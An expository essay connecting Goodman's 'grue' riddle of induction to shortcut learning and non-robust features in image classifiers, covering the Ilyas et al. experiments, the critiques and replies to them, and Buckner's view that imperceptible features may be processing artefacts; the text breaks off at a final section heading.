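# Non-robust features and shortcuts in image classifiers as tests of projectibility

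## Goodman's riddle and what an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a computer program that labels what a picture shows, for example as "cow" or "camel". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings come from training on labelled examples. They can be very accurate, but researchers found that many rely on things people would not think to use, such as the background behind an animal or the texture of its coat, or could not use, such as patterns in the pixels too faint for the eye to see.

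It is safe to rely on such a pattern only if it also holds in pictures from outside the training collection. Whether it will hold there is a question of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which philosophers debated long before anyone built a classifier. The version that fits classifiers best comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998). In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked which of the many patterns in past cases people may extend to new ones, and he used an invented colour word, "grue", to show why the question is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the puzzle as perhaps his most famous contribution.

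### The new riddle of induction

The old problem of induction, raised by David Hume, is that past regularities do not by themselves justify any prediction about the future. Goodman thought this problem had no answer and needed none. He held that the rules of induction, like the rules of deduction, are justified by their agreement with the inferences people accept in practice. Someone still has to write those rules down.

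An obvious first rule is that a generalisation gains support from its instances. Each piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. Goodman pointed out that this rule cannot hold for every generalisation. If one man in a room turns out to be a third son, that is no reason to expect the next man to be one. Goodman's predicate "grue" shows why we cannot dismiss this problem as a matter of coincidence.

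Pick some time t in the future. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Now suppose that people have examined 1,000 emeralds, all of them before t, and that every one was green. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, sets two arguments side by side:

- Emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on up to emerald 1,000. Therefore all emeralds are green.
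- Emerald 1 is grue, emerald 2 is grue, and so on up to emerald 1,000. Therefore all emeralds are grue.

All the premises are true, since any green emerald examined before t is also grue, and the two arguments have the same form. But if all emeralds are grue, then those not examined before t are blue. So the same thousand stones seem to support both the prediction that the next emerald after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Almost everyone thinks the green argument is good and the grue argument is worthless. Anyone who agrees has to find a difference between them or give up the green argument too, and induction with it. Saying that nature is uniform doesn't help, because a world where all emeralds are grue is uniform with respect to grue.

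Goodman called the predicate "green" projectible and "grue" unprojectible. To project a predicate is to extend it from the cases in a sample to cases outside it, and a predicate is projectible when the observed cases support doing so. In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) make projectibility relative to circumstances, so that a predicate is projectible in a given situation if and only if projecting it is reasonable in that situation. This relativity matters for classifiers because they often do well in one setting and badly in another.

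Many later writers, including some who apply the riddle to neural networks, use a looser definition on which a thing is grue if it is green before t and blue afterwards. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, notes that this is not the original form and that some proposed solutions work only for the looser one. A solution could work only there because a grue emerald on the looser definition changes colour at t, and there is plenty of evidence that gemstones don't do that. On Goodman's definition nothing changes colour, and a grue emerald dug up after t may have been blue since it formed. Whether a grue emerald is green or blue depends on whether someone happened to examine it before t. Goodman's version is the one that bears on classifiers, because the problem there comes from which photographs someone happened to collect.

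### Why the date in the definition is not the problem

Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat because its definition contains a date. Goodman's reply uses a companion word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. The four words then fit together like this:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
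| Blue things | bleen | grue |

The table works just as well in reverse. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define a thing as green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. To them, "green" would be the strange word whose definition mentions a time. So the objector needs a reason to start from "green" and "blue" that doesn't already assume they are the better words. As Speaks explains, a ban on predicates that can be defined in terms involving a time would rule out "grue", but also every other predicate.

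A ban would also rule out reasonable inductions. Thorn and Schurz give the example of estimating from a random sample what percentage of a group's members were born in France. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, but it is sensible to project.

Appeals to simplicity have a similar problem. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, observes that any crazy theory that agrees with the data can be made short and natural by devising a suitable language. He thinks limits on what people can directly measure offer a way out, but reports that seventy years after Goodman's book no solution is widely accepted.

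### Entrenchment and similarity

Goodman's own answer relies on a predicate's entrenchment, which he measured by how often people have projected that predicate, or any other that applies to exactly the same things, in the past. (A French speaker's projections of *vert* therefore count towards "green".) People project a predicate when they adopt a hypothesis containing it after checking some of the hypothesis's instances and before checking the rest. They have projected "green" many times, but hardly anybody has projected "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but disagree about new cases, Goodman's rule is to project the one whose predicate is much better entrenched.

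This does pick out green, but it makes the difference between a good induction and a bad one depend on the history of a language. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, counts this dependence as a threat to the reliability of inductive knowledge, though he adds that languages developed through contact with the world, so the record is not pure accident. A further worry for classifiers is that a pixel pattern nobody has noticed has no record of its own, so entrenchment counts against it before anyone has checked how well it predicts.

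In his essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine attributed the difference to human psychology. He wrote that "the intuitive answer" to why we expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue "lies in similarity" (quoted in Hatef). Two green emeralds strike people as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if both emeralds in the mixed pair are grue. Quine thought this sense of similarity was innate and presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it matches the regularities of nature well enough to make simple expectations come true (reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals whose sense of similarity led them to expect the wrong things would have left fewer descendants.

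In the same passage Quine went on to say that people outgrow this inheritance. Their standards of similarity change as they mature, and science eventually replaces them with standards drawn from theory, which can group together things that look nothing alike. So his account explains why green comes naturally to people, and it leaves open whether patterns that do not come naturally might project just as well. Natural selection had no occasion to tune anyone's eyes to faint regularities in digital photographs. (Other philosophers put the difference in the structure of the world itself, and look to science to discover which predicates match it.)

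### How a classifier is trained and tested

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the list has 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns this list into a probability for each possible label. It has adjustable settings called weights, often many millions, and training is a search for weights that produce the correct labels.

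The search needs a measure of error. The usual one for classification is cross-entropy, which is the average over the training images of

−log p

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If p is 0.9 the penalty for that image is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1 the penalty is about 2.3. The training program takes a batch of images, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The formula contains no term for cows or shapes or grass. Any pattern in the pixels that brings the penalty down will do.

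In this setting, a feature is any function of an image that yields a number a classifier can use. The average greenness of the bottom half of the picture is a feature, and so is a score for how closely an outline matches a cow's. A weighted sum of ten thousand scattered pixel values is also a feature, though no language has a word for it. Networks form their own features during training, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that standard training does not require that people be able to interpret them.

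A network with millions of weights may do well on its training images by memorising them, which would not help it classify new ones. Developers guard against this with a held-out test. They shuffle the whole collection, train on most of it and test on the rest. Because the split is random, the held-out images come from the same distribution as the training images, meaning that the same process produced and selected both. Memorised answers fail on the held-out images, and accuracy on these images is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from that source. If the network classifies 95 per cent of 10,000 held-out images correctly, the estimate is very likely to be within half a percentage point of the true figure.

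A classifier's accuracy on a random test split estimates its accuracy only on images from the same source. Thorn and Schurz list random sampling among the ideal conditions for induction, but a random split provides a random sample of the collection, not of cows. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a classifier was trained and those in which people use it, such as a new camera or a different country. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that assuming no shift is rarely justified in real-world settings, and that shifts can be hard to detect. One check they describe is to train a second classifier to tell the old images from the new ones, since there is a shift if it succeeds.

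### Cows on grass

Suppose someone collects 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Every cow is standing on grass and every camel on sand. At least two rules fit all the labels. One returns "cow" whenever the picture contains something cow-shaped, and the other whenever it contains grass.

Both rules score 100 per cent on a held-out test of 1,000 of the photographs, and they still score equally on another 10,000 from the same source. This is like examining more emeralds before t, since every green one is also grue. The rules disagree on a photograph of a cow on a beach, which the shape rule labels "cow" and the grass rule labels "camel". Geirhos and colleagues report that networks trained on real photographs have failed on cows in unexpected places such as beaches.

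Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like the grass rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). They trained a simple three-layer network, which did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between location and label, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting the pictures by location.

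The training pictures fit both a shape rule and a location rule, so something other than the data determined which one the network learned. Machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model through its architecture, error measure and training procedure. In the stars-and-moons case, the architecture was decisive. The three-layer network had a separate weight for each position in the picture, which makes location easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the shortcut. Inductive bias selects among rules that fit the evidence equally well, roughly as entrenchment does in Goodman's account and the innate sense of similarity does in Quine's. Collecting more data of the same kind is no substitute for inductive bias, and Geirhos and colleagues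 found that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

The parallel with grue is useful but loose. Nobody can examine a post-t emerald before t, but anyone can photograph a cow on a beach now. Classifiers are therefore good material for studying the riddle, because the competing projections can be tested. No single test eliminates all but one of them, though. The beach photograph counts against the grass rule but not against any other rule that returns "cow" for that picture, including rules about the texture of the hide.

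"Grass" is also a well-entrenched predicate, and cows do tend to stand on grass. The grass rule would be fine if every picture the classifier processed came from that collection of pastures and deserts. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. People who call a rule a shortcut have a wider range of conditions in mind. Failure under those conditions shows the limits of a regularity, which may still hold within a narrower range.

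So when a feature predicts well in one setting and fails in another, we still need to find out what kind of feature it is. It may be a contrivance like grue, a combination that matches the labels in one collection only because of how somebody assembled that collection. Its accuracy should then disappear on images from elsewhere. Or it may be a processing artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the network and the images, much as lens flare arises from light and glass. An artefact can carry information about the label, but we would expect it to vary with the design of the network.

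The remaining possibility is that the feature is a real regularity that people miss. If so, networks of quite different designs should find it independently, and it should keep predicting the label with new cameras and in new places.

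## Networks trained on images that look mislabelled

Nobody can tell by looking whether a pattern too faint to see belongs to the animal or only to the collection of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested such patterns by building training sets in which the faint patterns were the only useful guide to the correct labels of ordinary photographs. Nearly every image in these sets looks mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on them still labelled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

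### Adversarial perturbations

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph could make an accurate network mislabel it, even though the photograph looked the same to people. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation.

A program makes an adversarial example by the same method it uses to train a network, except that it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixel values to lower the penalty for a wrong label that the attacker has picked. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this penalty fastest, and scales back the total change whenever that change exceeds a set limit. This is called projected gradient descent.

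Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. They usually limited this size to 0.5, which, if the change is spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Perturbations within this limit reduced a standard network's accuracy from 95.25 per cent to zero.

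The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program finds the perturbation within the limit that raises the penalty most, then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on that perturbed image. A network trained this way got 70.90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images right under the same attack. On unaltered images it scored 90.83 per cent, about four points below the standard network. If perturbations only exploited faults in a network, it would be odd for a repair to lower accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues think accuracy falls because adversarial training discards information that predicts the label.

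### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions cover a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f turns an image x into a number, rescaled so that its average over the distribution is 0 and its variance is 1. For a positive number ρ, the feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and labels from the distribution. In words, f tends to be positive on images labelled +1 and negative on images labelled −1, and this tendency has an average strength of at least ρ.

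A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for a positive number γ, if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. For each image, an opponent picks the perturbation δ that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. The feature is robust if its average agreement is still at least γ.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ, including zero. The opponent can therefore make the feature's average agreement with the label negative, so that on average it points to the wrong class.

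Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score for furriness agrees with the label "cat" by 0.8 on average, and a permitted perturbation can lower the score by at most 0.1. Its agreement under attack is 0.7, so it is robust. A faint pixel pattern has an agreement of 0.3, but a permitted perturbation can shift it by 1, so its agreement under attack is −0.7 and it is not robust. Both features help on ordinary photographs, and standard training uses both because the penalty for error doesn't depend on which features an attacker could flip.

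The definition of a robust feature depends on two human choices. The first is the choice of dataset, which fixes the distribution, and a feature is useful or useless only relative to that distribution. The second is the choice of Δ, the set of changes to an image that are treated as irrelevant, which are usually changes people don't notice. The definition therefore includes the human sense of similarity that Quine used to explain why green comes naturally. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

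### Rebuilding the images from a robust network

The first experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, let alone delete some of them, so the experiment used an adversarially trained network as a filter. A network's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, and the final layer classifies the image using weighted sums of them, so these numbers are the features the network uses.

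For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a second image at random from the collection. They changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's list of numbers for it was close to the list for the original image, then gave it the original's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should be left over from the random starting image and so be unrelated to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the images again with a standard network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the standard way.

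| Training method and images | Ordinary test images | Attack, limit 0.25 | Attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the "robust" dataset produced a partly robust network, so a network's lack of robustness depends on what is in the images as well as on how networks learn. The images in the control dataset tend to look like their random starting images, so most of their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.68 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

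### Random and fixed target labels

The next experiment isolated the non-robust features more directly:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a target label that has nothing to do with what it visibly shows.
3. Perturb the image, within the limit, until the network assigns it the target label.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target label as if that were correct.
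5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each image gets a random label from the full list, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its own label. In the fixed-target set, each image gets the label of the next class on the list. Cats are labelled "deer", deer are labelled "dog", and trucks, the last class, are labelled "aeroplane", the first. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad classes of animal.

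| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing with equal probability | 10% | 11.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results are four to six times what guessing would achieve. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the classes are very unequal. "Dog" covers 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If every original class supplies equally many test images, a program that always answers "dog" scores 58 per cent, not far below 64.4. However, neither relabelled set would teach a network to always answer "dog". Random targets make all nine labels equally common. In the fixed-target set, the most common label is the class that follows "dog", and always giving that label would score about 10 per cent at most.

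The fixed-target set gave lower accuracy in both collections, but it is the stricter test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Discussion and Author Responses*, using the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that a perturbation can move by at most 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label. Perturbing each image towards its assigned label then gives the feature an average agreement of 0.1 with that label, and the data contain no opposite correlation to cancel it. A new network could learn this weak correlation and use the feature correctly on ordinary photographs. Success on the random-target set may therefore be partly due to robust features.

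With fixed labels, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat", so the feature's agreement with the assigned label starts at −1. The perturbation raises it to −0.9 at most. Anything the new network learns from this feature will lower its score on ordinary photographs.

In Goodman's terms, two rules fit the fixed-target set equally well. One returns "deer" for anything that looks like a cat, and the other for anything with the faint pattern that the first network associates with deer. The rules disagree on a normal photograph of a cat, so the test images show how far the network learned each. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network matched the true labels on 43.7 per cent of test images and the shifted labels ("deer" for a cat) on 16.2 per cent.

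They also built a fixed-target set with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should contain few predictive non-robust features. A network trained on that set matched the true labels on 5.8 per cent of images and the shifted labels on 65.5 per cent. So networks readily learn the visible rule when the faint patterns are missing.

### Why perturbations transfer between networks

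A perturbation computed to fool one network often fools others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reported this even for networks that have different architectures or were trained on separate sets of images, and found that the fooled networks often assign the same wrong label. It proposed that this happens because networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble one simple linear classifier.

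Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that if non-robust features are present in the data, separate networks trained on it will tend to find the same ones, and a perturbation that flips such a feature will mislead every network that uses it. If so, architectures that learn more from a fixed-target set made with one network's perturbations should also be more vulnerable to that network's perturbations. The researchers trained five architectures on a set made with a ResNet-50 network. The higher an architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images after this training, the more often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a standard network of that architecture.

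Shared non-robust features are probably not the only reason adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on standard ones, apparently because they disrupt features that correspond to visible parts of the object.

Ilyas and colleagues also fully analysed a simple mathematical case. Two classes of points follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the directions vary independently, this gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. Their weights are 1 and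 40. A typical point of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a shift of 0.2 along the narrow direction lowers the score by 8, to −3, which changes the classification. Yet the narrow direction is the more informative of the two, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the other's is only one. Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one defined by the spread of the data. For a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data spread equally in all directions. Adversarial training does not change the learned mean but makes the learned spread more even, so the classifier gives less weight to the narrow direction even though it is informative.

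### Leakage, distillation and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies from the team. Three of the comments offered other explanations for the relabelled sets.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute to accuracy. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, which were simple enough for him to prove robust, and trained a new linear classifier on these alone. It scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target set. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because more complex robust features might have leaked more. Goh compares it with a total of 88 per cent, but that is the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent. When trained on the fixed-target set, the classifier scored 6.81 per cent, which is worse than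 guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set, and Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy there. The 63.3 per cent for the random-target set should therefore carry less weight than the 43.7 per cent for the fixed-target set.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training images, and threw away every image it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all unperturbed and mislabelled, reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images. In another experiment, he had a network that reads handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A second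 network trained only on the clothing, with these labels, read 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that these experiments, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, are forms of distillation, in which one network passes what it has learned to another through its labels.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something passes from one network to the other, and said that this was their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might label a horse on green grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network would learn from this mistake that green goes with "frog", which would help it label real frogs. If the first network's features did not predict labels in general, passing them on would not help the second network label new photographs.

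This reply is persuasive for the photographs, but it does not fit all of Wallace's evidence. He also gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to memorise them, and trained another on adversarial examples from the first. The second network got 23 of the 32 original points right. Because the labels followed no regularity, it could learn only the first network's boundary around its training points. The CIFAR-10 experiment does not have this problem because neither network had trained on the test photographs.

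Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that do not use shared features. He trained ten extra networks of the same design and searched for changes that would fool the target network while those ten still classified the image correctly. With each pixel value allowed to move by up to 8/255, his perturbations fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time and transferred to a freshly trained network 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary perturbations of that size transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then built two fixed-target sets, one with each kind of perturbation. A network trained on the ordinary set matched the true labels on 23.7 per cent of test images, and a network trained on the other set matched them on 2.5 per cent.

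He also showed that such faults can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. He generated images that were almost all black or almost all white, added a little pixel noise, and gave 10 per cent of them the wrong label. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, classified almost every test image differently when the pixels were changed by 0.01. Fitting the mislabelled images had distorted its decision boundary.

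Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist too, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer and from which networks learn nothing, strengthen the link between transfer and real features. Both points seem right. They also stressed that networks trained on the fixed-target set learn the faint rule better than the visible one, but this is less well supported. It holds for their own perturbations, but in Nakkiran's run with ordinary perturbations of 8/255, the network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, by 40.4 per cent to 23.7. Which rule a network mostly learns seems to depend on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

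Nakkiran also called the definitions vacuous. He pointed out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on every image in the distribution and differs only on other images. Goodman built "grue" from "green" in much the same way. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definitions admit such hybrids, including one that Goh (2019) built in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* from a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. But they argued that hybrids cannot explain the fixed-target result. A perturbation would flip only the useless part of the hybrid, leaving the robust part paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned the hybrid would fail on ordinary photographs. Since the network classified 43.7 per cent of them correctly, at least some non-robust features must be predictive in their own right.

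### Telling bugs from features with an ensemble

Nakkiran had shown that both kinds of perturbation exist, but not how common each is in ordinary attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, devised a way to measure this. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, and average the probabilities that the copies give for an image before and after the perturbation. If the average hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a blind spot in one network, and they call it an adversarial bug. If the average changes a lot, the perturbation has altered features that the copies share. They divide this change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes, so a score near 0 marks a bug, and a score of 1 means that the copies treat the two versions as differently as two real photographs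 from different classes.

Whether an attack exploits bugs or shared features depends on how much it can change the image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, when each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, 64.3 per cent of successful perturbations scored below 0.1. At 3/255 the share fell to 39.6 per cent, and at 8/255 to 0.2 per cent. Bugs can be exploited with smaller changes, but when the limit is large enough, the usual attack almost always works through shared features.

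Two further results suggest that the score tracks a real difference. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary perturbed images (at a generous limit of 16/255) kept their false label 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for images perturbed by Nakkiran's method. Most of the latter went back to their true label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes do little harm, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, but the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed the same.

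Crawford and colleagues also repeated the original experiments and got 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's method, the figures fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent. They therefore replicated the central finding of 2019, though with a lower figure for the stricter test.

The "robust" dataset did less well. A network trained on it in the standard way kept 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack at 3/255, but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6. The 2019 results already showed signs of this gap, with 21.85 per cent against 70.90. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the shortfall partly to imperfect generalisation and partly to differences between the rebuilt images and normal ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued from a similar gap that robust features alone cannot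 make a network robust.

Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 worked through shared features, so a lack of protection against bugs could not account for it. They then rebuilt the images again, using the network trained on the "robust" dataset as the filter, and the results looked like images rebuilt from a standard network. They concluded that the robust features had non-robust ones mixed in, and that standard training on the rebuilt images had brought these back. If so, Ilyas and colleagues never fully separated the two kinds of feature in that dataset. The fixed-target result does not depend on that separation, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer.

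The ensemble score has a limitation for Goodman's question because it treats anything shared by several copies of one architecture, trained the same way on the same collection, as a feature of the data. The copies might share a regularity of real cats and deer, a quirk of the collection, or a side effect of the architecture, and the score would be the same.

Researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist, even after the work of Ilyas and colleagues, report Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They propose a geometric explanation. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class, most of which look like noise to people, vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of the class vary in about 10. A region that large passes close to almost any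 image, so a small change can move the image into it. In the most robust networks they tested, the number of directions fell to about 250. They accept the evidence for non-robust features, but argue that these cannot be the whole cause, because robust networks shrink the entire region and do more than ignore particular features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, identify another cause inside the network, which packs more concepts into its internal representation than that representation has dimensions.

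### Prediction within the distribution and beyond it

These disputes are mostly about how much of the vulnerability non-robust features explain. Showing that such features exist takes much less evidence, and the fixed-target experiment provides it. A network trained on images whose visible content pointed to the wrong label could still label new photographs correctly. Some pattern invisible to people must therefore go with the correct label outside the training set, because an accident of the training images would not have helped with new ones.

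Ilyas and colleagues checked their results on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that other researchers built with the same ten classes and slightly different data. The network trained on fixed targets scored 44 per cent, and the one trained on random targets scored 55 per cent. These scores make it unlikely that years of reusing the original test images had inflated the earlier results.

CIFAR-10.1 is still closely related to CIFAR-10, however, and the definition of a useful feature refers only to the distribution the images come from. If the way someone gathered or shrank the photographs left a faint trace that happened to differ between cats and deer, that trace would count as a useful non-robust feature. It would transfer between networks, support learning from wrong labels and get a high score from Crawford's ensemble, but it would be worthless on photographs from another source.

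Transfer between architectures is evidence against the idea that the patterns are peculiar to each network, but all the networks in these experiments were trained on the same few datasets. Testing whether the features occur in cats generally or only in CIFAR-10's images of them requires images from other sources, or altered images, and a way to vary how much a network relies on non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses adversarial training to reduce this reliance and measures how performance changes.

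## The proposal that imperceptible features are artefacts of processing

Networks trained on the relabelled images learned something that helped them with new photographs, so the faint patterns they used cannot all be random noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued that the patterns still need not belong to the cats and trucks in the photographs. They could be artefacts, which an instrument or processing method produces as it interacts with the world. Artefacts are often useful for prediction, but people who don't know where they come from can easily misread them.

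Buckner published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later that year. He thought the debate about Ilyas and colleagues' experiments had gone to extremes, with critics treating non-robust features as clumps of noise and defenders treating them as part of the data's own structure.

### Predicting from flares and overshoots

Lens flare is his most familiar example. When a strong light shines into a camera, rings or streaks appear in the photograph. They are useful for prediction because they carry information about the light's position and brightness. But there are no rings in the scene, and how they look depends as much on the lens as on the light.

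The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed its note. Someone who understands the effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

Buckner takes his third example from signal processing. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding smooth waves of different frequencies. The approximation is poor where the signal jumps, for instance from −1 to 1. Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves gets rid of it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

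The preprint adds an example from Buckner's time working in Germany. He often cycled through a forest where flickering sunlight gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged arc spreads across the field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the arc was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

Buckner thinks that the later layers of an image network, which work on a heavily transformed version of the picture, may well contain artefacts too. Researchers had already found artefacts in networks that generate pictures, early versions of which often produced a faint checkerboard pattern. They traced the pattern to an interaction between the statistics of the input and the step size with which the network moved its filters. Once they knew the cause, they could predict the checkerboards and reduce or remove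 them.

A held-out test cannot detect an artefact of this kind, because the artefact will recur and predict the label just as well whenever the same sort of network processes the same sort of images. In Goodman's terms, people can safely project from an artefact such as a lens flare as long as they keep using the same lens.

### Colours that only birds see

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern as an artefact just because people cannot see it. Most people have three types of colour receptor, but many animals have four. Plumage that looks dull to a person may look colourful to a bird, and those colours may explain why a mating display works. A biologist who ignored them would miss a real pattern.

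Networks might detect real patterns that people cannot. Buckner's main example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its shape. When DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered the field's prediction contest, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that networks succeed at this by finding "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features in being useful and hard for people to grasp. He thinks whether protein scientists should rely on them depends on whether they are artefacts and, if so, whether anyone can explain their origin.

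Buckner also disagrees with the usual reading of Quine on this point. Non-robust features fall outside people's innate sense of similarity, but Quine expected science to outgrow that sense. Buckner thinks Quine would probably have accepted features that people cannot perceive if using them made science more productive. But explanations in terms of such features may never give anyone a feeling of understanding. In a later paper, Buckner (2021) argued that networks' classifications of adversarial examples may even be correct.

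### Whether an artefact depends on someone's purpose

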